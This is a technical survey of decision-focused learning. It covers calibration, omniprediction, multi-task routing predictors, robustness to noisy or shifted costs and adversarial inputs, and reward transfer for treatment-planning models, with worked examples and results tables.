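The researchers tested the algorithm on ordinary image classifiers, not on decision-focused predictors. For a hospital deciding whether to treat skin lesions, the actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss before recalibration and almost equal to it afterwards. In a test with 500 random loss functions and three actions, about five rounds were enough, and the decisions themselves improved slightly. With 1,000 image categories, the gains were smaller and overfitting was more likely.

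The dependence on K is a serious limitation for routing. A driver has 70 possible routes on a grid of 5 × 5 junctions, but more than 35 billion on a grid of 20 × 20. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a similar obstacle to full calibration, where the number of possible predictions, and therefore the number of conditions to satisfy, can grow exponentially with the length of the predicted list.

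*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that approximate decision calibration also limits swap regret, which is what users could gain by consistently replacing one action with another, such as taking the river road whenever the forecast favours the motorway. The limit is proportional to the calibration error and the number of actions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the no-regret guarantee to nonlinear losses, for users who always take the action predicted to be best and for those who follow a smoothed version of that rule.

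*Persuasive Calibration* (2025) describes two other measures that cover all users at once. A sequence of forecasts is U-calibrated exactly when every user's average regret shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Calibration decision loss is the most that any user could gain from recalibrating the predictions.

### Omniprediction

Decision calibration doesn't guarantee that the predictor uses the features well, since even a constant forecast can pass. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and co-authors introduced in 2021, compares each user's result with rules that use the features directly. Let H be a set of such rules, for example all those that apply a threshold to a single feature. A predictor p̂ is an omnipredictor for a class of losses if, for every loss ℓ in the class,

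E[ℓ(Y, δ_ℓ(p̂(X)))] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(Y, h(X))] + ε,

where δ_ℓ is the best action according to the predictions. Each user can therefore do about as well with the shared predictor as with the best rule in H for that user's own loss, without any retraining. A constant forecast fails this test whenever H contains a rule that makes good use of the features.

Gopalan and co-authors showed that, for yes-or-no outcomes and a broad class of convex losses, a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated both overall and within many overlapping groups of cases, here defined by the rules in H. A larger H gives a stronger guarantee but makes the predictor harder to train and check. *Collaborative Prediction* uses a related condition, decision cross-calibration, which requires predictions to be right on average for each combination of the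 user's action and the action a benchmark rule would choose. With 70 routes, a single benchmark rule can produce up to 4,900 combinations.

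## One travel-time forecast shared by many routing tasks

Suppose a courier is choosing among three items of equal weight whose true values are 10, 6 and 5, and a predictor values them at 10, 1 and 2. If the courier's bag has room for one item, the solver picks the first, and regret is 0. If it has room for two, the same predictions lead the solver to pick the first and third, worth 15, instead of the first and second, worth 16, so regret is 1.

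Training on both bags would have prevented this mistake. The small bag only requires the first item to have the highest predicted value, while the larger one also requires the third to have the lowest. Predictions of (10, 2, 1) satisfy both. They fail if new packaging makes the first item take up two places, because the larger bag can then hold either the first item, actually worth 10, or the other two, actually worth 11 together. Choosing correctly requires the predicted values of the second and third items to add up to more than that of the first. Each of these tasks rules out some wrong predictions but never the true values.

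### One forecast or one for each task

In *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, Tang and Khalil (2022) train a predictor on several tasks at once. Their main example is a dispatcher who plans many trips in the same traffic. In a shortest-path task, a driver travels between two given points. In a travelling-salesperson task, a driver visits a list of stops and returns to the start by the quickest tour. The tasks have different feasible regions, but the travel time on each road is the same for every driver.

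In the paper's single-cost setting, the predictor outputs one list of travel times ĉ that every task's solver uses, so all the tasks test the same numbers. In the multi-cost setting, the tasks share the first layers of a neural network but have separate final layers, so each task gets its own list. This suits tasks whose costs differ, such as trips by van and by bicycle. But the separate lists don't have to agree, and one could be in minutes while another is ten times too large.

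Training in the single-cost setting minimizes a weighted sum,

total loss = Σ uₜ ℓₜ(ĉ),

where ℓₜ is a decision loss such as SPO+ for task t, and uₜ is that task's weight. The simplest version gives every task a weight of 1, which can let the tours dominate. The SPO+ gradient is twice the difference between two decisions, so it has an entry of 2 or −2 for each road that one decision uses and the other doesn't. Two tours of 20 stops can differ on as many as 40 roads, while two short routes may differ on only five or six.

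GradNorm, an earlier method for training neural networks with several losses, adjusts the loss weights during training to keep the tasks' gradients similar in size. Tang and Khalil compare it with equal weights, and test each weighting with and without an added squared-error term, as in a hybrid loss.

### Results with shared and separate outputs

The routing experiment used an artificial network of 30 locations. Travel times were a fourth-degree polynomial of ten features, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The tours visited 15 to 22 of the locations, and the shortest-path tasks used 54 two-way roads with various starting points and destinations. The predictor had a single layer, so it could not reproduce the polynomial exactly.

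With 100 training examples, the predictor that combined GradNorm with the squared-error term did best overall. Two-stage training gave a lower squared error but much higher regret. Adding the squared-error term consistently improved the decision-trained predictors. With 1,000 examples, training on several tasks lost its advantage over training a separate predictor for each task.

A second experiment used terrain maps from the video game Warcraft, divided into 12 × 12 grids, which three species (humans, nagas and dwarves) cross at different costs. Each species had its own output layers. The training data included the best paths but not the costs, so the researchers couldn't add a squared-error term. They used the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss (PFYL), which adds random noise to the predicted costs, solves for a path, and compares it with the best one. Sharing layers again helped when data were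 scarce, but separate predictors did as well or better with more data.

PFYL sets the scale of the outputs only relative to the size of the noise, which the developer chooses. Training on more species or paths would not put the outputs in minutes.

Tang and Khalil attribute the gains on small datasets to reduced overfitting, and the results fit this explanation. But the results don't show that the shared forecast would work for a new task, because every task in the evaluation was also a training task. The test examples had new features and travel times but the same destinations and stops, so the evaluation would not detect a forecast error that affects none of the training tasks. The study shows that several tasks can share a forecast, but not whether training on several tasks makes the forecast more reusable.

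### What additional tasks rule out

Intersecting the possibilities in this way is a standard technique in inverse optimization, where researchers infer costs from observed decisions. *Maximum Optimality Margin* (2023) describes how they convert each optimal decision into the set of cost vectors that would make it optimal, then look for a vector that lies in all the sets. Such a vector may not exist if the data are noisy or the costs vary with the context. Summing decision losses avoids this problem because it allows a small mistake on one task to avoid a larger one on another. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) studies a case close to the dispatcher's, in which one unknown cost vector stays fixed while the feasible region changes from problem to problem.

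Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning* which wrong predictions have a higher expected SPO+ loss than the true mean. If the costs c are symmetric around their mean, a prediction off by Δ has the same expected loss as the true mean exactly when the best decision for c almost always remains a best decision for c + 2Δ. When several tasks share the prediction, their excess losses add up, so the error raises the total expected loss unless this condition holds for every task.

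Suppose the second of two roads takes between 10 and 20 minutes longer than the first, with every value equally likely. Any predicted gap of 10 minutes or more, even 500, has the lowest possible SPO+ loss. Now add a second traveller who needs a known extra 15 minutes to reach the first road. Either road may be quicker for this traveller, and the expected loss is lowest only at a predicted gap of 15 minutes. Training on both travellers' trips therefore gives the true average gap, which the first traveller's trips alone don't determine.

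On a road network, some errors remain no matter how many trips the predictor trains on, because they never affect the comparison between two routes. On the one-way grid of 5 × 5 junctions, these errors were the potentials. The table extends the count for that grid to other sets of tasks.

| Trips that share the forecast | Outputs | Combinations that can affect a route | Combinations that cannot |
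|---|---|---|---|
| North-west to south-east corner | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Every possible trip on the same one-way streets | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| North-west to south-east and south-west to north-east | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Every trip on two-way streets, one time per street | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Every trip on two-way streets, a time for each direction | 80 | 56 | 24 |

Adding trips between every origin and destination on the same one-way streets doesn't change the count, but it does limit how wrong the 16 block differences can be. A trip around a single block is misrouted if the predicted difference for that block has the wrong sign, while a trip across the whole grid may never depend on that difference.

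Trips along both diagonals leave eight undetectable errors. The predictor can add the same time to all five streets that link one column of junctions to the next, because every route across the grid uses exactly one of them. The same error can occur between rows, and the grid has four gaps between columns and four between rows. Trips that can double back would expose these errors.

If two-way streets have a separate time for each direction, even training the predictor on every trip does not remove potentials from its forecast. The eastbound time on a street can be 10 minutes too long and the westbound time 10 minutes too short, and every round trip will still have the right total.

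None of these sets of trips fixes the common scale, and individual times can still vary somewhat when regret is zero. Some tasks must include a quantity already known in minutes, such as the second traveller's extra 15 minutes, to fix the scale, and some must let the driver choose between destinations to reveal the potentials.

Training only on tours also leaves some errors undetected. If the predictor adds 10 minutes to every road that meets a certain stop, all tours become 20 minutes longer, because each uses exactly two of those roads, so their ranking doesn't change. The predictor could make a different error like this at each of the 30 locations, whichever lists of stops it trained on. Shortest-path tasks can expose these errors, because some routes pass through a given location and others avoid it. Combining the two kinds of task, as Tang and Khalil did, therefore restricts the outputs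 more than adding more tours would.

### Trips in a new direction

Lee and colleagues, who proved the gradient theorem, tested predictors on constraints not used in training. They trained each predictor on trips from the north-west to the south-east corner of the grid, then used it for trips from the south-west to the north-east. Drivers still went east on the horizontal streets but now went north instead of south on the vertical ones. The table shows results for the most nonlinear data, averaged over five runs, with regret as a percentage of the lowest possible travel time. DBB estimates a gradient by interpolating between solver outputs, and LAVA compares the best route with neighbouring ones.

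| Training method | Squared error | Regret, training direction | Regret, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.59 | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| PEAR | 5.23 | 4.2% | 21.4% |
| PFYL | 5.64 | 5.2% | 32.3% |
| DBB | 5.65 | 14.8% | 31.1% |
| SPO+ | 6.24 | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| LAVA | 7.89 | 6.2% | 123.4% |

Regret for SPO+ rose almost tenfold, while regret for the predictor trained on squared error hardly changed. Ranking the methods by regret in the new direction gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by squared error. Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods memorized good paths instead of learning costs that transfer.

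Let n, s, e and w be the travel times on the north, south, east and west sides of a single block. A driver heading south-east, as in the training trips, compares n + e with w + s, a difference of (n − s) + (e − w). A driver heading north-east, as in the new trips, compares w + n with s + e, a difference of (n − s) − (e − w). The training comparisons therefore depend on the sum of n − s and e − w, while the new ones depend on the difference between them. Over the whole grid, none of the 16 new comparisons can be calculated from the 16 training comparisons.

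The same failure occurred on the least nonlinear data, where a simple predictor can be nearly exact. In the training direction, regret was 0.12% with SPO+ and 0.14% with squared-error training, so there was almost nothing to gain from training on decisions. In the new direction, regret rose to 9.4% with SPO+ but stayed at 0.14% with squared-error training. PEAR, which restores some of the error that the regret gradient removes, had a regret of only 0.32%.

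A dispatcher with trips in both directions could use these figures to choose a training method. If trips take about as long in either direction, squared-error training beats SPO+ on the most nonlinear data once more than about 27% of trips go in the new direction. It beats PEAR once that share exceeds about 60%.

### Other capacities and constraints

Changing a knapsack's capacity did less damage. Lee and colleagues trained with a capacity of 50% of the items' total weight and tested other capacities. These are the regrets on the most nonlinear data.

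| Training method | Capacity 30% | 50% (training) | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.25% | 2.29% | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| SPO+ | 1.98% | 0.76% | 1.19% | 3.07% |
| PEAR | 1.63% | 0.44% | 0.55% | 1.23% |

SPO+ still beat squared-error training at 30% and 70% capacity, but not at 90%. This is probably because training at 50% trains the predictor to separate the better half of the items from the worse half, which remains useful when the cutoff moves a little. At 90%, the solver has to identify the few worst items, and training at 50% would not have penalized errors in ranking those. PEAR did best at every capacity in the table even though its squared error was about a third higher than that of squared-error training, so accuracy was a poor guide to reuse in this task.

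In the portfolio test, the researchers trained without short selling and then allowed it. Without short selling, PEAR had a regret of 85% and squared-error training had 91%. When the investor could sell short up to 10% of the portfolio's value in any one stock, PEAR did worse, with a regret of 124% compared with 120% for squared error, and the gap widened as the researchers relaxed the limit. This fits the earlier point that training without short selling sets no lower bound on the forecasts for excluded stocks.

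Xu and colleagues found much smaller effects in three other tests. In a portfolio of 48 industries, they raised the maximum weight of each industry from 10% to 12%. The typical forecast error of the least accurate method was almost seven times that of the most accurate, but the two methods' regrets under the new limit differed by less than 1%.

A recommendation task tested the same predictors on choosing the best 5, 10 or 15 items for each user. At all three sizes, a linear predictor trained with SPO+ had 6% to 7% lower regret than ridge regression, which is trained for accuracy, but its typical error was 22% larger. Adding a squared-error term brought the error slightly below ridge regression's and raised regret by less than 1%. The third test scheduled energy storage and tilted the prices by varying amounts. SPO+ had lower average regret than ridge regression only at the largest tilt, and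 the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

These tests suggest that the harm depends on how much the new task relies on comparisons that the old one didn't involve. Reversing the vertical streets changed all the comparisons, while raising a limit by two percentage points probably changed few of them. The related paper *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) defines a distance between tasks based on decisions as well as features and outcomes, and uses it to derive a bound for adapting a predictor from one task to another.

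Research on larger problems has mostly reused patterns of decisions rather than predicted costs. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) describes PredOpt, a framework that applies a trained predictor to longer planning periods and larger sets of items without retraining it from start to finish. For a larger set, it runs the predictor on one subset at a time and gives each subset a share of the capacity. An optimizer then combines the results into a feasible plan. Because the method reuses a pattern of local decisions, its success would not show that predicted costs remain valid in larger problems.

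Nobody appears to have trained a decision-focused predictor on several tasks and then tested it on a task left out of training. In their 2023 survey, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues listed generalizing across related tasks as future research, and the later tests of new constraints all used predictors trained on a single task. To test this directly, researchers could train one predictor on some origins and destinations, hold back others, and measure whether regret on the held-back trips falls as the number of training tasks grows. The experiment should include trips in new directions, because trips on the same one-way streets wouldn't expose the potentials.

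For now, a developer who expects many unknown tasks has more reason to choose an accurate forecast, because the averages in Liu's result stay the same whichever roads are open. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) makes a similar argument for a model that generates possible outcomes, which different teams can use in their own optimization problems. A stable, specialized task may still justify its own model. The paper adds that even a shared model can fail if the new decision changes the outcomes, as when a new price changes demand. A dispatcher who sends every van down the quickest road could cause the same problem by creating a traffic jam there.

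## Robust training when costs are noisy or later shift

Researchers may call a decision-focused predictor "robust" because it can handle noisy travel times in the training data, tampered inputs, rare mornings when a usually good route is very slow, or traffic patterns that drift after training. None of these kinds of robustness guarantees good decisions when the decision problem itself changes, such as when somebody closes a road or adds a toll, or when a patient starts to value comfort above survival.

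### Regret on a single morning

Developers calculate training regret from one morning's travel times, but the best road that morning may not be the best on average. Suppose the motorway always takes 30 minutes. The river road takes 25 minutes on four mornings out of five and 70 on the fifth, when a drawbridge is up, and nothing in the features predicts when that will happen. The river road averages 34 minutes, so the motorway is the better choice. Yet on four mornings out of five, a driver who takes the motorway has an observed regret of 5 minutes.

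Over many mornings, observed regret averages 4 minutes for the motorway and 8 for the river road, so it correctly favours the motorway. In *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) note that observed regret always leads to the right predictor on average, but argue that it can mislead when data are few or noisy. With only five similar mornings in the data, there is a 33% chance that the bridge was never up, in which case training favours the river road.

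Surrogate losses can fail here even with unlimited data. Both SPO+ and PFYL train towards the road that was best each morning, which is the river road 80% of the time. PFYL settles on predictions for which its randomly perturbed solver also picks the river road 80% of the time. The average SPO+ loss is lowest when the predictor makes the river road 2.5 minutes faster than the motorway. Either way, the driver loses 4 minutes a day on average. (Travel times on the river road are highly asymmetric, so Elmachtoub and Grigas's guarantee for SPO+ doesn't apply.)

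With more than two options, symmetric noise can also cause a bias. Suppose three roads each average 30 minutes. The hill road never varies, while the other two vary independently by similar amounts. The hill road is quickest only when both others are slow, which happens on a quarter of mornings, while each of the others is quickest on three-eighths. Schutte and colleagues prove a similar result for simple choices like this one and argue that training therefore concentrates on the most variable costs.

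### Three replacement losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that rely less on the best decision for one morning.

- The robust optimization loss compares the predictor's decision with the one that has the lowest worst-case cost if the observed costs are somewhat wrong. Each cost can be off by up to a fraction ρ, and the fractions can add up to at most Γ. If both limits are 50%, a route with a single 24-minute street could take 36 minutes, while a route with five 5-minute streets could take at most 27.5. The loss uses the second route as its benchmark, although it was a minute slower that morning.
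- The top-k loss averages the regret relative to the k best decisions for the observed costs.
- The nearest-neighbour loss finds the k mornings with the most similar features, blends each one's costs with those of the current morning, and averages the regret over the blends.

With an equal blend of two independent mornings, the river road is best in 64% of cases instead of 80%, so training still favors it, but less strongly.

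The robust optimization and top-k losses change only the benchmark decision, so they don't change the gradient of exact regret. They still affect training because SPO+ and PFYL use that decision as a target.

The researchers trained linear predictors for routes on a 10 × 10 grid and tours of 20 stops, using 20 generated datasets for each setting. They multiplied the costs by random factors, which ranged from 0 to 2 at the highest noise level. The nearest-neighbour loss used k = 10 and equal blending. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best attainable cost.

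| Task | Noise | Training examples | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+, nearest-neighbour | PFYL | PFYL, nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | none | 100 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Grid | high | 100 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Grid | none | 1,000 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Grid | high | 1,000 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| Tour | high | 100 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

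With 100 examples, the new losses did significantly better than the original ones in 24 of 36 comparisons on the two routing tasks, and never significantly worse. With 1,000 examples, they did better in 13 and worse in 4, and three of those 4 had no noise. In a third task, scheduling machines around real electricity prices, only two differences were significant, both in favour of the new losses. The nearest-neighbour loss was the most effective overall.

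The regrets on noisy data are high partly because each decision is compared with the best one in hindsight, so even decisions based on a perfect forecast of the average costs would have some regret.

The nearest-neighbour loss moves the training costs closer to their averages, which remain valid whichever roads are open. But it compares only the routes that the training constraints allow, so adding shifts or potentials to the predictions still doesn't change the SPO+ loss. The top-k loss also trains on the next-best routes, which might help if the best route closes, although it treats all k routes as equally good. Schutte and colleagues did not test either loss on a changed problem, and they describe robustness to such changes as "not well-studied".

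### An uncertainty set inside the solver's problem

A developer can also make the decision itself more cautious. In robust optimization, the solver assumes that the true costs lie somewhere in an uncertainty set around the prediction, and minimizes the worst case. If the set is a ball of radius ϑ, the worst-case cost of a decision z is

max (ĉ + u)·z = ĉ·z + ϑ‖z‖, where the maximum runs over all errors u of length at most ϑ.

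The added term favours decisions spread over several options. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, use a solver that minimizes ĉ·z + (γ/2)‖z‖². Varying γ gives the same range of decisions, with a larger γ meaning more caution. They train the predictor to minimize the average true cost of this solver's decisions. If the developer added the caution only after training, the predictor would have been trained for a different solver from the one in use.

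This changes the meaning of the prediction. Suppose a fleet operator can divide vehicles between two roads that take 30 and 40 minutes, this time with no crowding. With γ = 20, the share sent down the first road is

½ + (ĉ₂ − ĉ₁)/40, limited to between 0 and 1.

With an accurate forecast, the solver sends 75% of the vehicles down the first road, and the average trip takes 32.5 minutes. Sending them all that way would cut the average to 30. The training loss measures only actual travel time, so it is lowest when the predicted gap between the roads is at least 20 minutes, which is large enough to stop the solver from hedging. Training turns the prediction from the centre of a set of plausible costs into a setting for how far the solver should move from an even split.

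Tan and colleagues also develop a convex surrogate, RSPO+. In its standard version, the best prediction is twice the average cost, here (60, 80), and the gap of 20 is just enough to send every vehicle down the first road. Tan and colleagues prove that the surrogate leads to the best decisions as long as γ stays below a threshold, 20 in this example. At γ = 40, the doubled forecast again splits the vehicles 75–25, and more data would not remove the extra 2.5 minutes.

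The same thing happens if the operator trains the predictor at γ = 20 and later raises γ to 40. Any change to the objective also has to account for the doubled travel times, so a toll worth 12 minutes has to count as 24. An operator who knows about the doubling can correct for it, but Tan and colleagues also describe a second training step that follows the gradient of the true decision cost. In the two-road example, that cost is the same for every gap above 20, so the second step doesn't preserve the factor of two.

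Tan and colleagues tested RSPO+ against SPO+, least squares and caution added after training on transportation and portfolio problems. They report that RSPO+ had the lowest decision loss or came close to it. Its advantage was clearest with few samples, many decision variables or a predictor too simple for the data. This advantage often came with larger prediction errors.

The cautious solver can limit the harm from small errors, including those caused by drift, because a small change in the forecast moves only some of the vehicles. Closing a road, however, changes the feasible region, which the theory assumes is fixed. If training has exaggerated the gap between two roads' predicted costs, those costs may also be wrong relative to a third road's.

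### Rare but large regrets

An ambulance dispatcher may accept a slightly slower average trip to avoid an occasional very slow one. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst 1 − α fraction of outcomes, so α = 0.9 averages the worst tenth.

In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) train predictors to reduce the CVaR of regret, which differs from the CVaR of travel time. In their example, route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes nine times out of ten and 60 minutes otherwise. Another alternative, B′, usually takes 40 minutes, but one time in ten a fast tunnel is open and it takes 5.

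| Chosen route | Average time | CVaR of time | CVaR of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with B as the alternative | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 24 | 60 | 30 |
| A, with B′ as the alternative | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| B′ | 36.5 | 40 | 10 |

In the second pair, minimizing the CVaR of regret selects B′, which is slower nine times out of ten and 6.5 minutes slower on average. The measure penalizes missing the open tunnel more heavily than the usual delay. This may suit an investor judged against the best portfolio in hindsight, but A would be better for a patient waiting for an ambulance.

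The training method multiplies the gradient for each example by a weight,

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ/η − 1))),

where ℓ is the example's loss, η is the α-quantile of the losses in the current batch, and β sets how sharply the weight changes. With β = 10 and η = 20, an example with a loss of 30 has a weight of 0.993, while one with a loss of 10 has a weight of 0.007. The solver and the form of the prediction stay the same. Because η is shared by all the examples in a batch, training concentrates both on unlucky outcomes and on conditions that the predictor handles badly.

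Mandi and colleagues built test data in which the cost of some streets is a tenth of its usual value 80% of the time and three times its usual value otherwise. They made similar changes to knapsack and portfolio data. The table shows the CVaR of regret at α = 0.9, averaged over five random seeds.

| Data | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
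| Routes, with rare high costs | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, with rare low values | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio, with rare losses | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The weights more than halved SPO+'s tail regret on the altered routes and knapsacks, but made almost no difference on standard data. On the altered routes, the improvement over ordinary squared-error training was smaller than the variation between seeds. The paper says that SPO+ achieved low average regret on the altered data, but its tables report only tail regret. SPO+ may also have used the altered streets more often than their average cost justified, because it follows the more frequent outcome, as it did with the river road.

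The reweighted predictions contain a safety margin, like the shop's demand forecast. To make the solver choose A over B, the predictor must output a longer time for B than for A, although B is 6 minutes faster on average. A company that reused these outputs for ordinary deliveries, where only the average matters, would lose an average of 6 minutes per trip. The right margin also depends on the constraints, because A's tail regret is 10 minutes when the alternative is B and 25 when it is B′. Training on tail regret protects against rare travel times in the same problem, but opening or closing another road can make the margin wrong.

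### Tampered inputs

An early experiment on deliberate attacks, Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten decision-focused methods with two-stage training. The attacker slightly changes the features z that the predictor receives:

z̃ = z + ε · sign(∇J),

where J is either the prediction error or the decision loss, and ε limits the change to each feature. The sign gives the direction in which changing a feature raises J. For the decision loss, the attack used the same smoothed gradient as each method's training.

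In a knapsack task based on electricity prices, all the predictors had large forecast errors. Those with the lowest regret before the attack were the most robust to attacks on prediction error and the least robust to attacks on decisions. In the portfolio task and a route-finding task on Warcraft maps, forecast errors were generally low and both kinds of attack did little damage. On the maps, the method with the highest forecast error was also harmed most.

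Farhat hypothesizes that predictors are more vulnerable to attack when their outputs lead to good decisions despite being far from the true values. The evidence is suggestive, but much of it comes from comparing three tasks that also differ in their data and solvers, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Some methods may also have looked robust because their smoothed gradients gave the attacker poor directions. Outputs at the wrong scale can't alone explain the vulnerability, because the effect of the tampering is scaled by the same factor.

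A predictor that resists these attacks won't necessarily work under new constraints or a new objective, because the attacks leave the optimization problem unchanged. A constant forecast, for example, would resist them perfectly. But if Farhat's hypothesis is right, keeping the outputs close to the true values could help with both the attacks and changes to the problem.

### Drift after training

Travel times can also change gradually, for example as a new suburb fills with commuters. Capitaine and colleagues' *Online Decision-Focused Learning* addresses this by updating the predictor after each decision, in a setting where both the data and the objective can change from round to round. It smooths the decision problem to get a usable gradient, and uses an approximate optimizer with random perturbations because the training loss is non-convex.

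The paper bounds the expected dynamic regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of a sequence of predictors chosen with hindsight for each round. This standard is stricter than comparison with one fixed predictor. On a simple knapsack problem, the researchers compared the method with online training for accuracy.

This is the only approach described here that is designed for a changing objective, but it adapts only after seeing the results. Its guarantee covers the total over many rounds, not the first decision after a sudden change. For example, after the river road closes, Forecast B predicts 90 minutes for the motorway and 40 for the hill road, when they actually take 30 and 40. If a developer adjusts both predictions after every trip using the ordinary SPO+ gradient and a step size of 0.5, each update narrows the 50-minute gap between them by 2 minutes. Drivers therefore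 take the slower hill road for 25 trips and lose 250 minutes in total. With accurate forecasts for both roads, they would have taken the motorway from the first trip.

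## Treatment models after the goals of care change

Sharma, Gottesman and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, use a case like the following to explain why a decision-focused model may fail when the reward changes. A hospital has a model of how patients respond to a cancer drug and uses it on a ward where the priority is shrinking the tumour. A palliative-care team then reuses the model. The drug acts the same way on the team's patients, but the team cares more about side effects than tumour size.

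The planner needs a reward and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The palliative team replaces only the reward. This is enough if the transition model is accurate, because the drug's effects on the body don't depend on what the team wants. In the paper, the reward is a weighted sum of known parts. If tumour shrinkage has weight w and avoiding side effects has weight 1 − w, the team changes w when the goals of care change.

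### Two patient variables, one of which counts

In an invented case, a doctor decides each month whether to give a dose. A dose shrinks the tumour by 3 mm and adds 1 point of toxicity, and a share k of the patient's toxicity remains the following month. The true k is 0.8, so one dose causes 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 point-months of toxicity. The total reward is w times the millimetres of shrinkage, minus 1 − w times the point-months of toxicity. The planner therefore recommends a dose whenever

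3w > (1 − w)/(1 − k).

With the true k, that means whenever w is above 0.625. The table compares three models that differ only in k.

| k in the model | Gives doses when w is above | Regret per month, w = 1 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 (true) | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first ward, w is 1 and toxicity doesn't count. The planner gives a dose every month whatever k is, so every value of k has zero regret and training on regret can't correct a wrong one. On the palliative ward, at w = 0.5, the planner still gives a dose every month if it uses the model with k = 0, because that model predicts that toxicity will stay at 1 point when it actually climbs towards 5. The model with k = 0.95 overestimates toxicity, so at w = 0.75 the planner withholds a drug that is worth giving.

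Earlier researchers, including those who developed value-equivalent models, saw this freedom as an advantage, because a good model is easier to find when there are many. Sharma and colleagues reply that those models can differ greatly once the reward changes, and that nothing in decision-focused training favours the ones that transfer.

### The robust objective

Their remedy uses the same freedom. If many models do equally well on the training reward, the developer can look among them for one that also does well under other preferences. The robust decision-focused objective is

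maximize the average of J_w(θ) over w, subject to J_w̄(θ) ≥ δ.

Here θ stands for the parameters of the transition model, and J_w(θ) is the true return (the total discounted reward) of the policy that the planner computes from the model for preference w. The average is over a range of preferences that the developer states in advance. The training preference is w̄, and δ is the lowest acceptable return under it. The paper's formula is a minimization because it measures policies by their Bellman error, which is zero for the best possible policy. The surrounding text makes clear that the aim is high return across the range.

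In the monthly dose example, a developer might average over w = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Any k between about 0.67 and 0.89 leads to the right decision at all five weights. The floor on the training return has no effect, since every k satisfies it. A finer grid of weights would narrow the range around 0.8.

For training, the researchers turn the floor into a penalty and minimize

average error over the grid + λ · error at w̄.

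A very large λ gives ordinary decision-focused training, while λ = 0 ignores the training reward. The procedure adjusts λ according to whether the model meets the floor. At each step, the planner computes a policy for every w on the grid, and the researchers measure each policy's error under the true dynamics. They also need to know how a small change in θ would change each policy. The slope of the planning error is zero at the planner's solution, so they differentiate that condition (implicit differentiation) instead of tracing every step of the planner's calculation.

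The paper supports the method with a theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that decision-focused training does harm. For a robust model under a given preference, the error in the predicted values is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ε measures the model's one-step error for that preference. For an ordinary decision-focused model under a new preference, the limit is γ·r/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.9 this limit is 90r, but no two total rewards can differ by more than 10r, so it would hold for any model. A simulation with 20 states provides better evidence. After training at w̄ = 0.2, the decision-focused model's actual error at weights above 0.8 was larger than the robust model's guaranteed maximum.

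### One number for two directions

In the monthly-dose example, anyone with toxicity records could estimate k. The researchers also built an artificial task, 2D-World, in which the model is too simple to be right everywhere.

An agent moves on a plane, one direction at a time. Each step moves it 1.5 units in the first direction or 5 in the second, but the model must use the same step size for both. The first part of the reward is 5 per step while the first coordinate is at most 2.5, and −1 per step beyond that. The second part rises with the second coordinate up to 13, then drops to −201 per step beyond that. Training used only the first part (weight w = 1), and the tests used values of w from 0.8 to 1.

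The decision-focused model learned a step length close to 1.5. When the agent stands at 10 in the second direction, this model predicts that the next step will end at 11.5, but the step actually ends at 15, over the cliff. A model fitted for likelihood, the counterpart of two-stage training, learns the average of the two step lengths, 3.25. It predicts 13.25 and so correctly flags the step as dangerous. It also wrongly rules out a safe first step in the other direction, but that mistake is much less serious.

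The decision-focused model performed much worse on rewards other than the one it was trained on. The likelihood-trained model transferred better, and the robust model transferred best while losing almost no return on the training reward.

The order was the same in Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The reward subtracts 1 for each time step and 0.1 for each use of the engine, and the weight on time during training was 0.95. The researchers found several decision-focused models for this task. When they lowered the weight to 0.94, one model still did well and another did very badly. At higher fuel penalties, the decision-focused models saved fuel but never got the car to the top.

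### The cancer simulator

The medical test closest to the palliative-care example uses a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours under the drug temozolomide. The true dynamics are a system of differential equations, while the learned model is linear. The planner decides each month whether to give the drug. Training used a weight of 0.75 on tumour reduction, and the tests used weights from 0.5 to 1.

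For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, policies from the robust model reduced the tumour's diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who could tolerate more, both models' policies reduced it by about 50%. The robust model had a higher average return over the whole range, even when the researchers required it to match the decision-focused model's return on the training reward.

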